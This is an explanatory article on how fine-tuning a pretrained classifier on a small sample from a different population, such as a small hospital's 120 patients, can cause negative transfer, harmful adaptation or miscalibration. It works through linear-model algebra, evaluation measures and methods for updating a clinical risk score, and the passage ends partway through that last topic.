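# When fine-tuning a pretrained classifier on a small sample from a different population makes it worse

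## What counts as harm from fine-tuning, and compared with what?

Fine-tuning means taking a model trained on one dataset and continuing its training on another, usually much smaller, dataset. It is a form of transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task or population to do better on a related one. Fine-tuning has an obvious use in medicine, where large hospitals and national registries hold records on tens or hundreds of thousands of patients, while a small hospital may have a few hundred, of whom only a dozen or two had the outcome its doctors want to predict.

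Suppose a large university hospital has built a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of admission, and a small hospital in another region wants to use it. The large hospital's patients are the source population, its model is the source model, and the training that produced the model is pretraining. The small hospital's future patients are the target population. Its staff have looked up the outcomes of 120 past patients, and these labelled cases are the target sample.

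The small hospital now has three options. It can use the source model unchanged. It can train a model of the same kind from scratch on its own 120 cases, which gives a target-only model. Or it can fine-tune the source model, which means starting from that model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and adjusting some or all of them so that the predictions fit the 120 cases better.

Using data from elsewhere often improves a model, even for a hospital with far more than 120 cases. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) built models for a hospital in Lund, Sweden, to predict which heart-attack patients would have a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. The hospital had 6,718 patients of its own, and a national registry supplied another 159,903 from other centres. The model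 built on Lund's patients alone was worse than every model that used the national data at distinguishing patients who had an arrest from those who did not.

A fine-tuned model can perform worse than a model trained only on the target sample, or worse than the unmodified source model. Either failure can occur without the other.

### Worse than starting from scratch

Stevo Bozinovski demonstrated in 1981, with images of letters, that training on one task can hinder learning on another. The usual name for this is negative transfer, and for a long time it had no exact meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied one. Write $P_T$ for the target population and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. The target risk of a model $h$ is its average loss over that whole population:

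$$R_{P_T}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{P_T}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big]$$

where $x$ stands for a patient's inputs and $y$ for the outcome.

Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $S$ the source data and $T$ the target data. Then $A(S,T)$ is the model that the algorithm produces from both, and $A(\emptyset,T)$ is the model that the same algorithm produces with the source data taken away. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R_{P_T}(A(S,T)) > R_{P_T}(A(\emptyset,T))$$

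and the difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. If the small hospital's fine-tuned network misclassifies 18% of future patients, and the same network trained from a random start on the 120 cases misclassifies 15%, the gap is three percentage points. A negative gap means that the source data helped.

Wang and colleagues intended their definition for methods that train on source and target data together. Fine-tuning uses the two in sequence, and the small hospital receives only the parameters learned from the source records, never the records themselves. The definition still applies because the source data influence the fine-tuned model through those parameters.

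The inequality uses the same $A$ on both sides, although the best model anyone could build from the target data might seem a more natural comparison. Wang and colleagues considered two versions of that comparison and rejected both. One compares the best possible algorithm that has access to the source data with the best possible algorithm that doesn't. Under that definition negative transfer never happens, because an algorithm given the source data can ignore them and do exactly as well as the best algorithm without them.

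The other version keeps one specific algorithm on the left and puts the best possible target-only algorithm on the right. Nobody can compute the right-hand side, because nobody can search all algorithms. Under this version, a mediocre algorithm that uses no source data would also be wrongly counted as a case of negative transfer, merely because a better algorithm exists. Comparing an algorithm with itself, with and without the source data, avoids this problem because any difference must come from the source data.

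The same source data can hurt one algorithm and help another. Wang and colleagues tested several methods of classifying photographs of office objects with the help of product images from Amazon. They had deliberately corrupted many of the Amazon images and their labels. Adding this data lowered accuracy by 20.5 points for an older method that matches features between the two sets of images, but raised it by 7.2 points for a method that trains an image generator alongside the classifier. A claim that a source population causes negative transfer should therefore name the algorithm.

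The condition also applies to one particular target sample. With a different 120 patients, the small hospital would get a different fine-tuned model and a different target-only model, and the inequality might reverse. Studies usually average over many samples, which is right for judging a method, but the hospital has only one.

The drawback of the clean definition is that a large neural network trained from a random start on 120 cases usually performs poorly, so beating it proves little. A logistic regression with five predictors, fitted to the same 120 patients, might outperform both that network and the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned network still beat the one trained from a random start, no negative transfer would have occurred by the definition, yet the hospital would be better off with the regression. Wang and colleagues' condition isolates the effect of the source data, which is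 what a researcher needs, but someone choosing a model to install should compare every serious candidate.

### Worse than leaving the model alone

One of those candidates is the source model as delivered, which the small hospital can use without any training. For many hospitals this is the default, so fine-tuning has to improve on it to be worthwhile. Harmful adaptation occurs when the adapted model does worse on the target population than the unmodified source model.

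In *MedAdaptAgent*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved medical-imaging models to new sites and counted "harmful replacements", updates that lower performance on held-out local images relative to the pretrained model. For classifiers, with about 12 labelled images per site, they tried two rules for choosing among the same candidate models. One rule picked the model that scored highest on the labelled images. The other replaced the pretrained model only when there was evidence of improvement over it, and led to 30.8% fewer harmful replacements. Comparing with the pretrained model doesn't show whether the adapted networks would have beaten networks trained on the 12 images alone, though they quite possibly would have, since 12 images are very little to train on.

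The table below shows invented AUROCs for four small hospitals. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

| | Unmodified source model | Target-only model | Fine-tuned model | Negative transfer? | Harmful adaptation? |
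|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | no | yes |
| Hospital 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 | yes | no |
| Hospital 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| Hospital 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 | no | no |

At Hospital 1, the source model already suited the local patients, and fine-tuning made it worse. A researcher who compared the fine-tuned model only with the target-only baseline would still report a gain of 0.04. At Hospital 2, the source model suited the local patients poorly. Fine-tuning improved it, but training a new model on local data alone would have worked better. A researcher who compared the fine-tuned model only with the unmodified source model would miss this and report a gain of 0.05.

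The two baselines give different verdicts on fine-tuning exactly when the fine-tuned score falls between them. In that case the stronger baseline is the one that matters to patients, so fine-tuning is worth using only if it beats both.

*Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations* (2026) transfers models of maternal and newborn outcomes between populations and compares the fine-tuned model with both the unmodified model and one trained from scratch on the target data. The fine-tuned model outperformed the unmodified one for every outcome, but it differed little from the one trained from scratch, except for stillbirth when the African data were the target. A comparison with the unmodified model alone would have made fine-tuning look more useful.

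Readers have to check which baseline an author means, because the same term can be used with different baselines. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) adopts Wang and colleagues' definition, which uses a target-only baseline. A few pages later, it describes a method for adapting a face detector whose result is never worse than the source detector, and concludes that the method avoids negative transfer. That does not follow from the definition, because the adapted detector could still be worse than one trained only on target data. From here on, "negative transfer" refers only to performing worse than the target-only model, and "harmful adaptation" only to performing worse than the unmodified source model.

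### How two populations can differ

If the small hospital's patients were a random sample of the large hospital's, there would be little reason to fine-tune at all. The case for adaptation, and much of the danger in using the source model untouched, comes from differences between the populations. They come in three kinds, which a logistic regression makes easy to see. Such a model computes the log-odds of the outcome as

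$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K$$

where $p$ is the patient's risk and the $x$'s are inputs such as age or blood pressure.

The populations can differ in their inputs, $P(x)$. The small hospital may see older patients, but patients with identical records still have the same risk in both populations. Clinical researchers call this a case-mix shift, and machine-learning researchers call it a covariate shift.

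Two populations can differ in how common the outcome is, $P(Y=1)$. Having sicker patients would be enough to change that, so Elayan and colleagues isolated the effect in simulations by changing only the intercept $\beta_0$. Raising it by 0.9 multiplied every patient's odds of the outcome by about 2.5 and increased the share of patients with the outcome from roughly 10% to roughly 20%. Something similar happens in diagnosis when a disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given the findings equal the odds before seeing the findings times a factor that depends on the findings. Only the odds before seeing the findings have changed, so every patient's odds change by the same multiple.

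Finally, the populations can differ in how the outcome depends on the inputs, $P(Y \mid x)$, in ways that a change of intercept cannot describe. This is usually called concept shift or predictor–outcome association shift. Elayan and colleagues gave one predictor a coefficient of 0.5 in the target population and 0.9 in the other, so a one-unit rise in that predictor multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 1.6 in the target population and 2.5 in the other. A model trained on the other population therefore puts too much weight on that predictor when it is used in the target population.

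*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives a hospital example of each for a bedside monitoring model trained on records from Boston. A specialist heart centre may admit patients with higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, so the model predicts higher risks even though no more patients deteriorate. The rate of deterioration, about 4.4% per five-minute window in the Boston data, may differ at a new hospital. If staff there intervene earlier, fewer patients will deteriorate from the same physiological state.

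That last example has nothing to do with biology, and Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that much of the trouble has similar non-biological causes. Clinicians order a laboratory test because they suspect something, and hospitals differ in what their clinicians suspect and when. A powerful model can learn to predict a patient's outcome from the fact that a test took place on a weekend, or that an X-ray came from a particular machine. Such patterns predict well at the source hospital but may be worthless elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues note that differences in how common a disease is are much easier to accommodate, at least in simple linear models.

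The three kinds do not matter equally for negative transfer. Wang and colleagues moved a classifier between two similar sets of photographs, one from a webcam and one from a better camera, with labels for 30% of the target training images. When they distorted every source image but kept the labels, the gap for one widely used method stayed at −6.5 points, meaning the source data still helped. When they corrupted both images and labels at a rate of 70%, the gap rose to 1.8 points, meaning the source data hurt, and at 90% it rose to 8.2. This suggests that labels that contradict the target population do more harm than distorted images, but the experiment used one easy pair of image sets with artificial damage, so it is weaker evidence for any particular threshold.

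*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the different kinds of difference between hospitals occur together more often than not. For instance, a change in who is eligible for a dataset can at the same time alter the inputs, the frequency of the outcome, and the relation between inputs and outcome.

### The verdict depends on the measure

Wang and colleagues' condition leaves the loss $\ell$ open. Everything so far has used accuracy or AUROC, and another measure can reverse the verdict.

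AUROC concerns ranking only. If someone divided every predicted risk by 100, the order of the patients would stay the same and so would the AUROC, though no doctor could use the numbers. Calibration is the property that would suffer: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. A standard check fits a small regression on the target population,

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

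where $\hat p$ is the model's prediction. The calibration slope is $b$, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when $b$ is held at 1, ideally 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average.

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual result, coded 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 adds 0.49 if the outcome occurs and 0.09 if it does not. Lower is better, but what counts as a good score depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do.

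*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which these measures changed in different ways after a model was updated. ADNEX, which estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, ranked tumours well in 894 new patients but underestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of 0.81. The researchers then recalibrated it by re-estimating only an intercept and one overall slope. The AUROC stayed at 0.911 because the order of patients did not change. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, but accuracy at the recommended cut-off of 10% risk for advanced surgery fell from 0.794 to 0.691.

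The update left AUROC unchanged, improved the Brier score and made accuracy much worse. The drop in accuracy is misleading because accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Recalibration raised the predicted risks, which put about 13 more cancers above the 10% cut-off, along with about 105 more benign tumours. That cut-off makes sense only for someone who considers a missed cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary operation. Net benefit, which uses that weighting, rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

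Van Calster and colleagues draw a general rule from this. A measure is "proper" if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives the true risks. The Brier score is proper, but accuracy at a cut-off other than 50% is not, so it can fall even when a model's predicted risks move closer to the true ones. The size of the Brier improvement may be overstated, since the researchers recalibrated and scored the model on the same 894 patients.

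Proper measures can disagree among themselves too. In the simulations by Elayan and colleagues where one coefficient differed between populations, the target-only model had the lowest median AUROC (0.777) and the worst Brier score. Models that borrowed the other population's coefficients and re-estimated only the intercept ranked patients better, but they had the worst calibration slopes (0.807 and 0.749) because they inherited a coefficient that was too large. Borrowing data therefore helped when judged by AUROC but caused negative transfer when judged by calibration slope. Counts of harm based on AUROC alone, like those that Gu and colleagues give for classifiers, can miss a fine-tuned model that ranks patients as well as before but has become badly overconfident.

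A model's performance can also change when the model itself hasn't. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) distinguishes between prognosis and diagnosis. In prognosis, the inputs, such as age and cholesterol, usually come before the outcome and help cause it, so a change in the mix of patients changes a well-calibrated model's AUROC but leaves it calibrated. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so a change in how common the disease is worsens calibration but leaves the AUROC the same.

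The limited evidence from practice is consistent with this. Across 1,170 published re-tests of 342 cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, though only 16 of the re-tests were of diagnostic models.

The small hospital has to compare all the candidate models on the same target patients. If the source model had an AUROC of 0.82 at the university hospital and the fine-tuned model has 0.76 locally, the drop is not evidence that fine-tuning did damage. Patients who are all elderly and frail may just be harder to rank by mortality risk.

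### Forgetting is a different loss

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at its original task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and measure it on the source population. For instance, *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network's accuracy on ImageNet declined during fine-tuning.

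At the small hospital, the equivalent would be a fine-tuned model that predicts deaths at the university hospital less well than before. This alone does not harm the small hospital, since a model may forget a great deal about the university hospital's patients while getting better at predicting local deaths. The university hospital also still has its own copy. Forgetting becomes a practical problem when one model has to serve both hospitals, or when the local population later comes to resemble the source population. It can also contribute to harmful adaptation if the model loses information it needed to predict local deaths and 120 cases are too few to relearn it.

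## Why can fitting a small target sample make a model worse?

Fine-tuning reduces one kind of error and increases another. The university hospital's model makes mistakes at the small hospital because the two sets of patients differ. A model trained only on the small hospital's 120 cases makes mistakes because that is too few to estimate its parameters accurately. A fine-tuned model has some of both errors. For linear regression, we can calculate the total error with a few lines of algebra.

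### The trade-off in a linear model

Suppose the outcome is a number, such as days spent in hospital, and equals a weighted sum of $p$ inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\beta_T$ be the coefficients that are correct for the target population, and $\beta_S$ the coefficients of the source model. Assume that the source sample was so large that $\beta_S$ has no sampling error of its own. Assume also that the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between a model's coefficients and $\beta_T$ is then the average squared error that the model adds to the noise, which no model can predict. For the unmodified source model this is

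$$D = \lVert \beta_S - \beta_T \rVert^2$$

The target-only model has coefficients $\hat\beta_T$, which come from least squares on $n$ target cases. They are right on average over many samples, but in any one sample each coefficient misses by a random amount with variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. Over $p$ coefficients, the expected squared error is

$$V = \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

An adapted model puts weight $w$ on the target fit and $1-w$ on the source model, so its error is

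$$w(\hat\beta_T - \beta_T) + (1-w)(\beta_S - \beta_T)$$

Squaring this and averaging over target samples gives a term for each part and a cross term. The cross term is zero because $\hat\beta_T$ is right on average, which leaves

$$(1-w)^2 D + w^2 V$$

With 20 inputs, a noise variance of 1, a squared distance $D$ of 0.1 and a weight of one half, the adapted model's error is $(D+V)/4$. The last column of the table uses the best weight for each sample size, which is discussed below.

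| Target cases | Unmodified source model | Target-only model | Adapted, $w=0.5$ | Adapted, best $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.083 |
| 120 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Adapting halfway gives a model that loses to the unmodified source model when $(D+V)/4$ exceeds $D$, that is, when $V > 3D$, which here means fewer than about 67 cases. It loses to the target-only model when $(D+V)/4$ exceeds $V$, that is, when $D > 3V$, which here means more than 600 cases. Adapting halfway is therefore harmful adaptation with 40 cases and negative transfer with 1,000. With 120 cases, the adapted model beats both baselines.

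So a hospital with very few cases mainly risks making a model worse when it already worked tolerably well, while one with many cases risks keeping a source model it no longer needs.

Refitting all the coefficients from scratch ($w=1$) gives an error of $V$, which is worse than the source model's error when there are fewer than 200 cases. With 120 cases, a full refit raises the error by two thirds, while moving the coefficients halfway to their refitted values lowers it by a third, so whether the sample improves the model depends on how far the coefficients move.

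The differences are small compared with the noise. Including the noise variance of 1, the average squared prediction error at 120 cases is 1.10 for the source model, 1.17 for the refit and 1.07 for the halfway model.

### The best weight depends on something nobody knows

Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best weight,

$$w^* = \frac{D}{D+V}$$

and an error of $DV/(D+V)$, which is never larger than $D$ or $V$. A hospital that knew this weight would never lose to either baseline. It wouldn't even have to hit it exactly. The algebra shows that an adapted model beats the source model whenever $w$ is less than twice $w^*$. It beats the target-only model whenever the weight on the source is less than twice its best value. At 120 cases $w^*$ is 0.375, so anything up to 0.75 improves on the source model.

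The hospital can work out $V$ from the number of inputs, the number of cases and the scatter of its outcomes. It cannot work out $D$ in the same way, because $D$ is the distance to $\beta_T$, which the hospital is trying to learn.

The obvious estimate of $D$, the squared distance between $\hat\beta_T$ and $\beta_S$, is too large on average, because sampling error separates the two fits even if the populations are identical. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) make this point in *Data enriched linear regression*. They faced the problem at Google, which had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and a larger panel of volunteers. In the example, the estimate averages $D+V$, which is 0.267 at 120 cases, while the true $D$ is 0.1. Putting 0.267 into the formula for the best weight gives 0.62 instead of 0.375, so the hospital would give too much weight to its own noisy fit.

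Subtracting $V$ corrects the estimate on average, but the estimate still varies from sample to sample. With 120 patients, its standard deviation is about 0.08, nearly as large as the quantity being estimated. The estimated difference between the populations could therefore be close to zero in one sample and almost twice the true difference in another.

Wang and Lin (2026), in *Divide-and-shrink*, prove for a simple case that a hospital can't make borrowing safe by first testing for a difference between the populations and borrowing from the source only if it finds none. Whatever significance level the hospital chooses, there is some size of difference for which testing first does worse, on average, than using the target data alone. The harm comes from moderate differences, which are large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably. If $D$ were 0.2 in the example, the source model would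 be worse than the target-only model at 120 cases, but a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference in about one sample in eight.

Estimating the best weights directly can also make a model worse. In simulations with five coefficients and 300 cases from each population, Wang and Lin split the target estimate into two parts and chose a weight for each by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total error. The result was worse than the target-only fit when the populations were similar, because the weights were too unstable.

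One kind of rule does come with a guarantee. Chen and colleagues describe a version of the James–Stein estimator, a classic method of pulling noisy estimates towards a fixed point. In the notation used here its weight is

$$w = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{(p-2)\,\sigma^2/n}{\lVert \hat\beta_T - \beta_S \rVert^2}\right)$$

The rule gives the target-only fit more weight when the two fits are further apart. With 120 cases and a squared distance of 0.267, that weight is 0.44, close to the ideal. If the model has at least three coefficients, the rule has a lower expected squared error than the target-only fit, however different the populations are. Wang and Lin prove a similar guarantee relative to the target-only fit for a wider range of problems.

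No such rule can offer the same protection against harmful adaptation. If the two populations are identical, $D$ is zero and the source model is already perfect, so any weight on the local cases adds error. Only leaving the source model unchanged guarantees never doing worse than it. The lack of protection matters to the small hospital because, at 120 cases, the source model is the stronger of its two baselines.

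### Training steps set the weight

Fine-tuning software has no setting called $w$. It has a learning rate and a number of training steps, and in linear regression these determine the weight exactly. Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression*, start gradient descent at the source coefficients and run it on the target sample. After $k$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$, the weight on the target fit is

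$$w_i = 1 - (1-\alpha\lambda_i)^k$$

Here $i$ labels a direction, meaning a particular combination of inputs, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the target patients vary along it.

Suppose each step closes 1% of the remaining gap between the current coefficients and the target fit. In the example with 120 patients, stopping after 47 steps is best. From step 138 onwards, the fine-tuned model is worse than the source model, even though every step improves its fit to the 120 patients. Penalties that pull the coefficients towards the source model limit the weight on the target fit in much the same way as stopping early.

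The weight differs by direction. If the local patients vary widely in age but hardly at all in some blood marker, the coefficient for age moves quickly and the one for the marker barely moves. This makes sense because the local estimate is least reliable where the patients vary least. Obst and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a cubic curve with 60 target points and 600 source points. It came closer to the true curve than a mixture with one weight for all coefficients, even when they used the true curve to choose that weight.

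The same experiment shows that the harm can be limited to some cases. The source points lay between 0 and 3, and the target points between −3 and 1. After 50 steps, the fine-tuned curve was still clearly worse than the target-only curve between −2 and −1, where the source had no data. After 405 steps, it was better almost everywhere. A fine-tuned clinical model could likewise improve on average while getting worse for patients the source hospital rarely saw.

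More training steps aren't always better. In a simulation with 15 inputs, Obst and colleagues found that 10 steps of fine-tuning helped over a wide range of sample sizes. Fine-tuning for 50 steps helped only when the target sample was extremely small, because the coefficients had nearly reached the target-only fit. In a linear model with more cases than coefficients, training eventually converges to that fit. Training for too long therefore loses the benefit of the source data, and causes harmful adaptation if the sample is small, but it can't make the model worse than the target-only model.

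### What the linear example leaves out

The thresholds of 67, 200 and 600 cases come from one invented example, and several of its simplifications make small samples look better than they are. One is the formula $p\sigma^2/n$, an approximation that is too low when $n$ is not much larger than $p$. For normally distributed inputs the exact value is $p\sigma^2/(n-p-1)$, which raises each threshold by 21 cases.

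A yes-or-no outcome makes a much bigger difference, because a patient who survives, when nearly everyone survives, carries little information. If a fraction $\pi$ of patients have the outcome and the inputs have modest effects, the sampling error of a logistic regression is roughly

$$V \approx \frac{p}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}$$

With 20 inputs and an outcome in 10% of patients, this is about $222/n$. If $D$ is again 0.1, now measured in log-odds, a full refit performs worse than the source model when there are fewer than roughly 2,200 cases, instead of 200.

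The example also treats $D$ as a single number, but the benefit of re-estimating depends on which coefficients differ. Suppose only the intercept differs, because the outcome is more common at the small hospital for reasons the inputs don't capture. The hospital can then re-estimate the intercept alone. In the linear example, that means estimating one number instead of 20, which removes the full difference of 0.1 and adds a sampling error of $1/120$, or 0.008. If the same difference were spread evenly over 20 coefficients, re-estimating one of them would remove only 0.005 and add 0.008.

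Hospitals also don't ultimately care about squared error in the coefficients. Simulations by Elayan and colleagues showed that borrowing from another population can improve ranking but worsen calibration, so the crossover may differ between AUROC and calibration.

### When there are more parameters than cases

So far there have been more target cases than coefficients. A neural network may have thousands of times as many parameters as cases, and this changes the effect of a bad source model. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) analyses this situation in linear regression, where the mathematics is still manageable.

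Take a model with 200 coefficients and 120 patients. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those patients perfectly. The data determine the coefficients along 120 directions and carry no information about the other 80. Boharon and Dar fit the target data with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained coefficients, and then let the penalty shrink towards zero. One might expect the influence of the pretrained model to vanish with it, and when cases outnumber coefficients, it does. Otherwise, with a single pretrained model, the coefficients approach

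$$\hat\beta_{\min} + P_0\,\hat\beta_S$$

where $\hat\beta_{\min}$ is the smallest set of coefficients that fits the target data perfectly, and $P_0$ keeps only the part of the pretrained model that lies in the undetermined directions. Ordinary fine-tuning ends at the same point. Each gradient step is a combination of the target patients' inputs, so it can't move the model in a direction along which none of them vary.

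Fine-tuning therefore cannot remove all of a poor pretrained model's error. With 200 coefficients and 120 cases in random directions, training never changes the coefficients in the remaining 80 directions, so 40% of the source model's squared error remains on average, however long the training runs. A model trained from zero keeps its coefficients at zero in those 80 directions, so its error there is different. Starting from the source model helps only if its coefficients are closer to the truth than zeros would be.

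A stronger target-only baseline is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Boharon and Dar report a condition from earlier work by Dar and colleagues under which a single pretrained model beats the best-tuned ridge regression. It applies to uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs and a source task that is a noisy version of the target task. In the notation used here,

$$D + \frac{p\,\sigma_S^2}{|p-n_S|-1} < \lVert \beta_T \rVert^2$$

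where $n_S$ is the number of source cases and $\sigma_S^2$ the noise in their outcomes. The fraction is the source model's own sampling error, which the simpler example left out. It can be enormous. With 128 coefficients and $\sigma_S^2 = 1$, a source model trained on 1,280 cases contributes 0.11, and one trained on 140 contributes 11.6. A pretrained model can thus cause negative transfer between two very similar populations simply because its makers had barely more cases than coefficients.

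Boharon and Dar find that combining several pretrained models can remove the negative transfer that a single one causes, because the models' independent errors partly cancel. But if each source model was also fitted to fewer cases than it has coefficients, they all underestimate the coefficients by the same factor on average. Rescaling the coefficients corrects this, whereas adding more models doesn't. The experiments use synthetic data, so they establish the mechanism without showing how often it matters for real networks.

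### Distorted features

Unlike linear regression, which has a single layer of coefficients, a neural network has many, and fine-tuning usually changes them all at once. The lower layers turn an input, such as an X-ray, into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, or head, combines the features into a prediction. A network fine-tuned for a new task often gets a new head with random starting values, because the old head predicted different classes.

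Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how this can damage good features. As a simple illustration, suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, and a pretrained network computes that sum as its only feature. The new head multiplies the feature by a number that starts at 0, and the correct value is 1. In the target sample, only $x_1$ varies.

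Training the head alone, which is called linear probing, brings the multiplier to 1, and the model is right for both inputs. Fine-tuning adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. Training stops when the prediction for $x_1$ is correct, which happens when the multiplier is about 0.79 and the weight on $x_1$ in the feature is about 1.27, because their product is 1. The weight on $x_2$ in the feature hasn't changed, so the model multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 when the right number is 1. The model now fits the sample perfectly but has lost the pretrained feature's correct relative weighting of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which it needs for patients who differ from the sample.

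Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten pairs of image datasets. They trained on one dataset in each pair, such as sketches, and tested on the other, such as photographs of the same objects. On new images from the training population, fine-tuning was more accurate on average, 85.1% against 82.9%. On images from the other dataset, it was less accurate, 59.3% against 66.2%. Stopping earlier did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used the test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Fine-tuning then reached 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

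Part of the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the simplified theory, features change only along directions present in the training data. But in one of the real networks, the features of the different images moved nearly as much on average as those of images from the training population (0.0167 versus 0.0188). Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything gave more persuasive evidence. The features in that network moved about 20 times less, and average accuracy on the different images across the ten tests rose to 68.9%. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) adds a second reason why this order helps. The head grows larger while it trains alone, which also keeps later changes to the features small.

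These results don't directly show the harm that concerns a small hospital. Kumar and colleagues had at least 20,000 training images per task, and they tested on populations other than the one they had trained on. They compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which is also a form of adaptation, and both methods beat training from scratch. The results could still be relevant to small samples because 120 patients may not cover even their own population, in which case many future local patients would differ from the sample in directions it didn't include. Kumar and colleagues make this point, but they also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning overtook linear probing on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The small hospital has perhaps only 12 deaths among its 120 cases, which would put it below that threshold.

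The argument also assumes that the pretrained features suit the target task, which a high score on the source task doesn't guarantee. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, trained a network on small colour photographs and used it to read handwritten digits. The network classified 70% of the photographs correctly after 5 passes through them, and 95% after 200 passes. With the features frozen, the 5-pass version read digits much more accurately than the 200-pass version (96.5% against 88.5%). When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the full set of digits, the 200-pass version was slightly better (99.5% against 99.3%). A hospital that tests a source model with its features frozen may therefore learn little about how well the model will perform after fine-tuning.

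There is still no general theory of when starting from a pretrained model reduces the need for target data. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes these conditions as poorly understood and studies them in a highly simplified two-layer network.

### The same cases can give different models

Unlike least squares, fine-tuning a neural network usually gives a different answer each time it is run on the same data, because the software draws the starting values of the new head at random and shuffles the order of the cases. Two runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices, can fit the 120 patients equally well and still give different predictions for the next one. This variation between runs adds error that $V$ doesn't include.

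Kumar and colleagues give some idea of how much fine-tuning runs can vary. They fine-tuned a network three times to classify satellite images of North America. Its accuracy was 56.5% on new North American images (90% confidence interval ±0.3 points) and 32.0% on images of Africa and Europe (±3.5 points). The runs varied more on Africa and Europe because the training data did not constrain them there. Linear probing, which trains only the head, scored 36.6% on those images with almost no variation, since it has a single best solution.

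Three runs are few, and the training set was far larger than a small hospital's. With only 120 cases, the data constrain the network much less, so the seed probably matters more. A hospital that fine-tunes once and gains two points of accuracy over the source model can't tell whether the model is better or the seed was lucky. Repeating the run with several seeds would show how much of the gain depends on the seed, but it wouldn't remove the sampling error, because every run would learn from the same 120 patients.

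## What happens when a clinical risk score is updated on few patients?

Many clinical risk scores are logistic regressions, and statisticians have studied for more than twenty years how much a hospital should change one when it has few patients of its own. Fitting a logistic regression involves no random seed, so fitting it twice to the same patients gives the same model. If an update makes the model worse, the cause is which patients the hospital happened to have, or how much of the model it re-estimated from them.

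### Four ways to update a score

A risk score with $p$ predictors gives a patient the log-odds $Z_0 = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) order the methods for updating a score so that each re-estimates more of it from the new patients than the one before.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
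|---|---|---|
| None | $Z_0$ | 0 |
| New intercept | $a + Z_0$ | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | $a + b\,Z_0$ | 2 |
| Refitting | $\alpha' + \beta'_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta'_p x_p$ | $p+1$ |

Adding $a$ multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. If the factor is 2, a risk of 5% becomes 9.5% and a risk of 20% becomes 33%. The slope $b$ multiplies every original coefficient, and a value below 1 brings high and low risks closer together.

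Both kinds of recalibration leave the AUROC unchanged as long as $b$ is positive, as Su, Jaki and colleagues point out in *A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models*. This happened with the ovarian tumour model. Refitting can change how patients are ranked, which can raise or lower the AUROC.

Refitting keeps the source model's list of predictors but discards all its coefficients, so the result is in effect a model fitted only to the target patients. With few patients, its estimates may be "unbiased but very unreliable" (Steyerberg, 2019, *Updating for a New Setting*).

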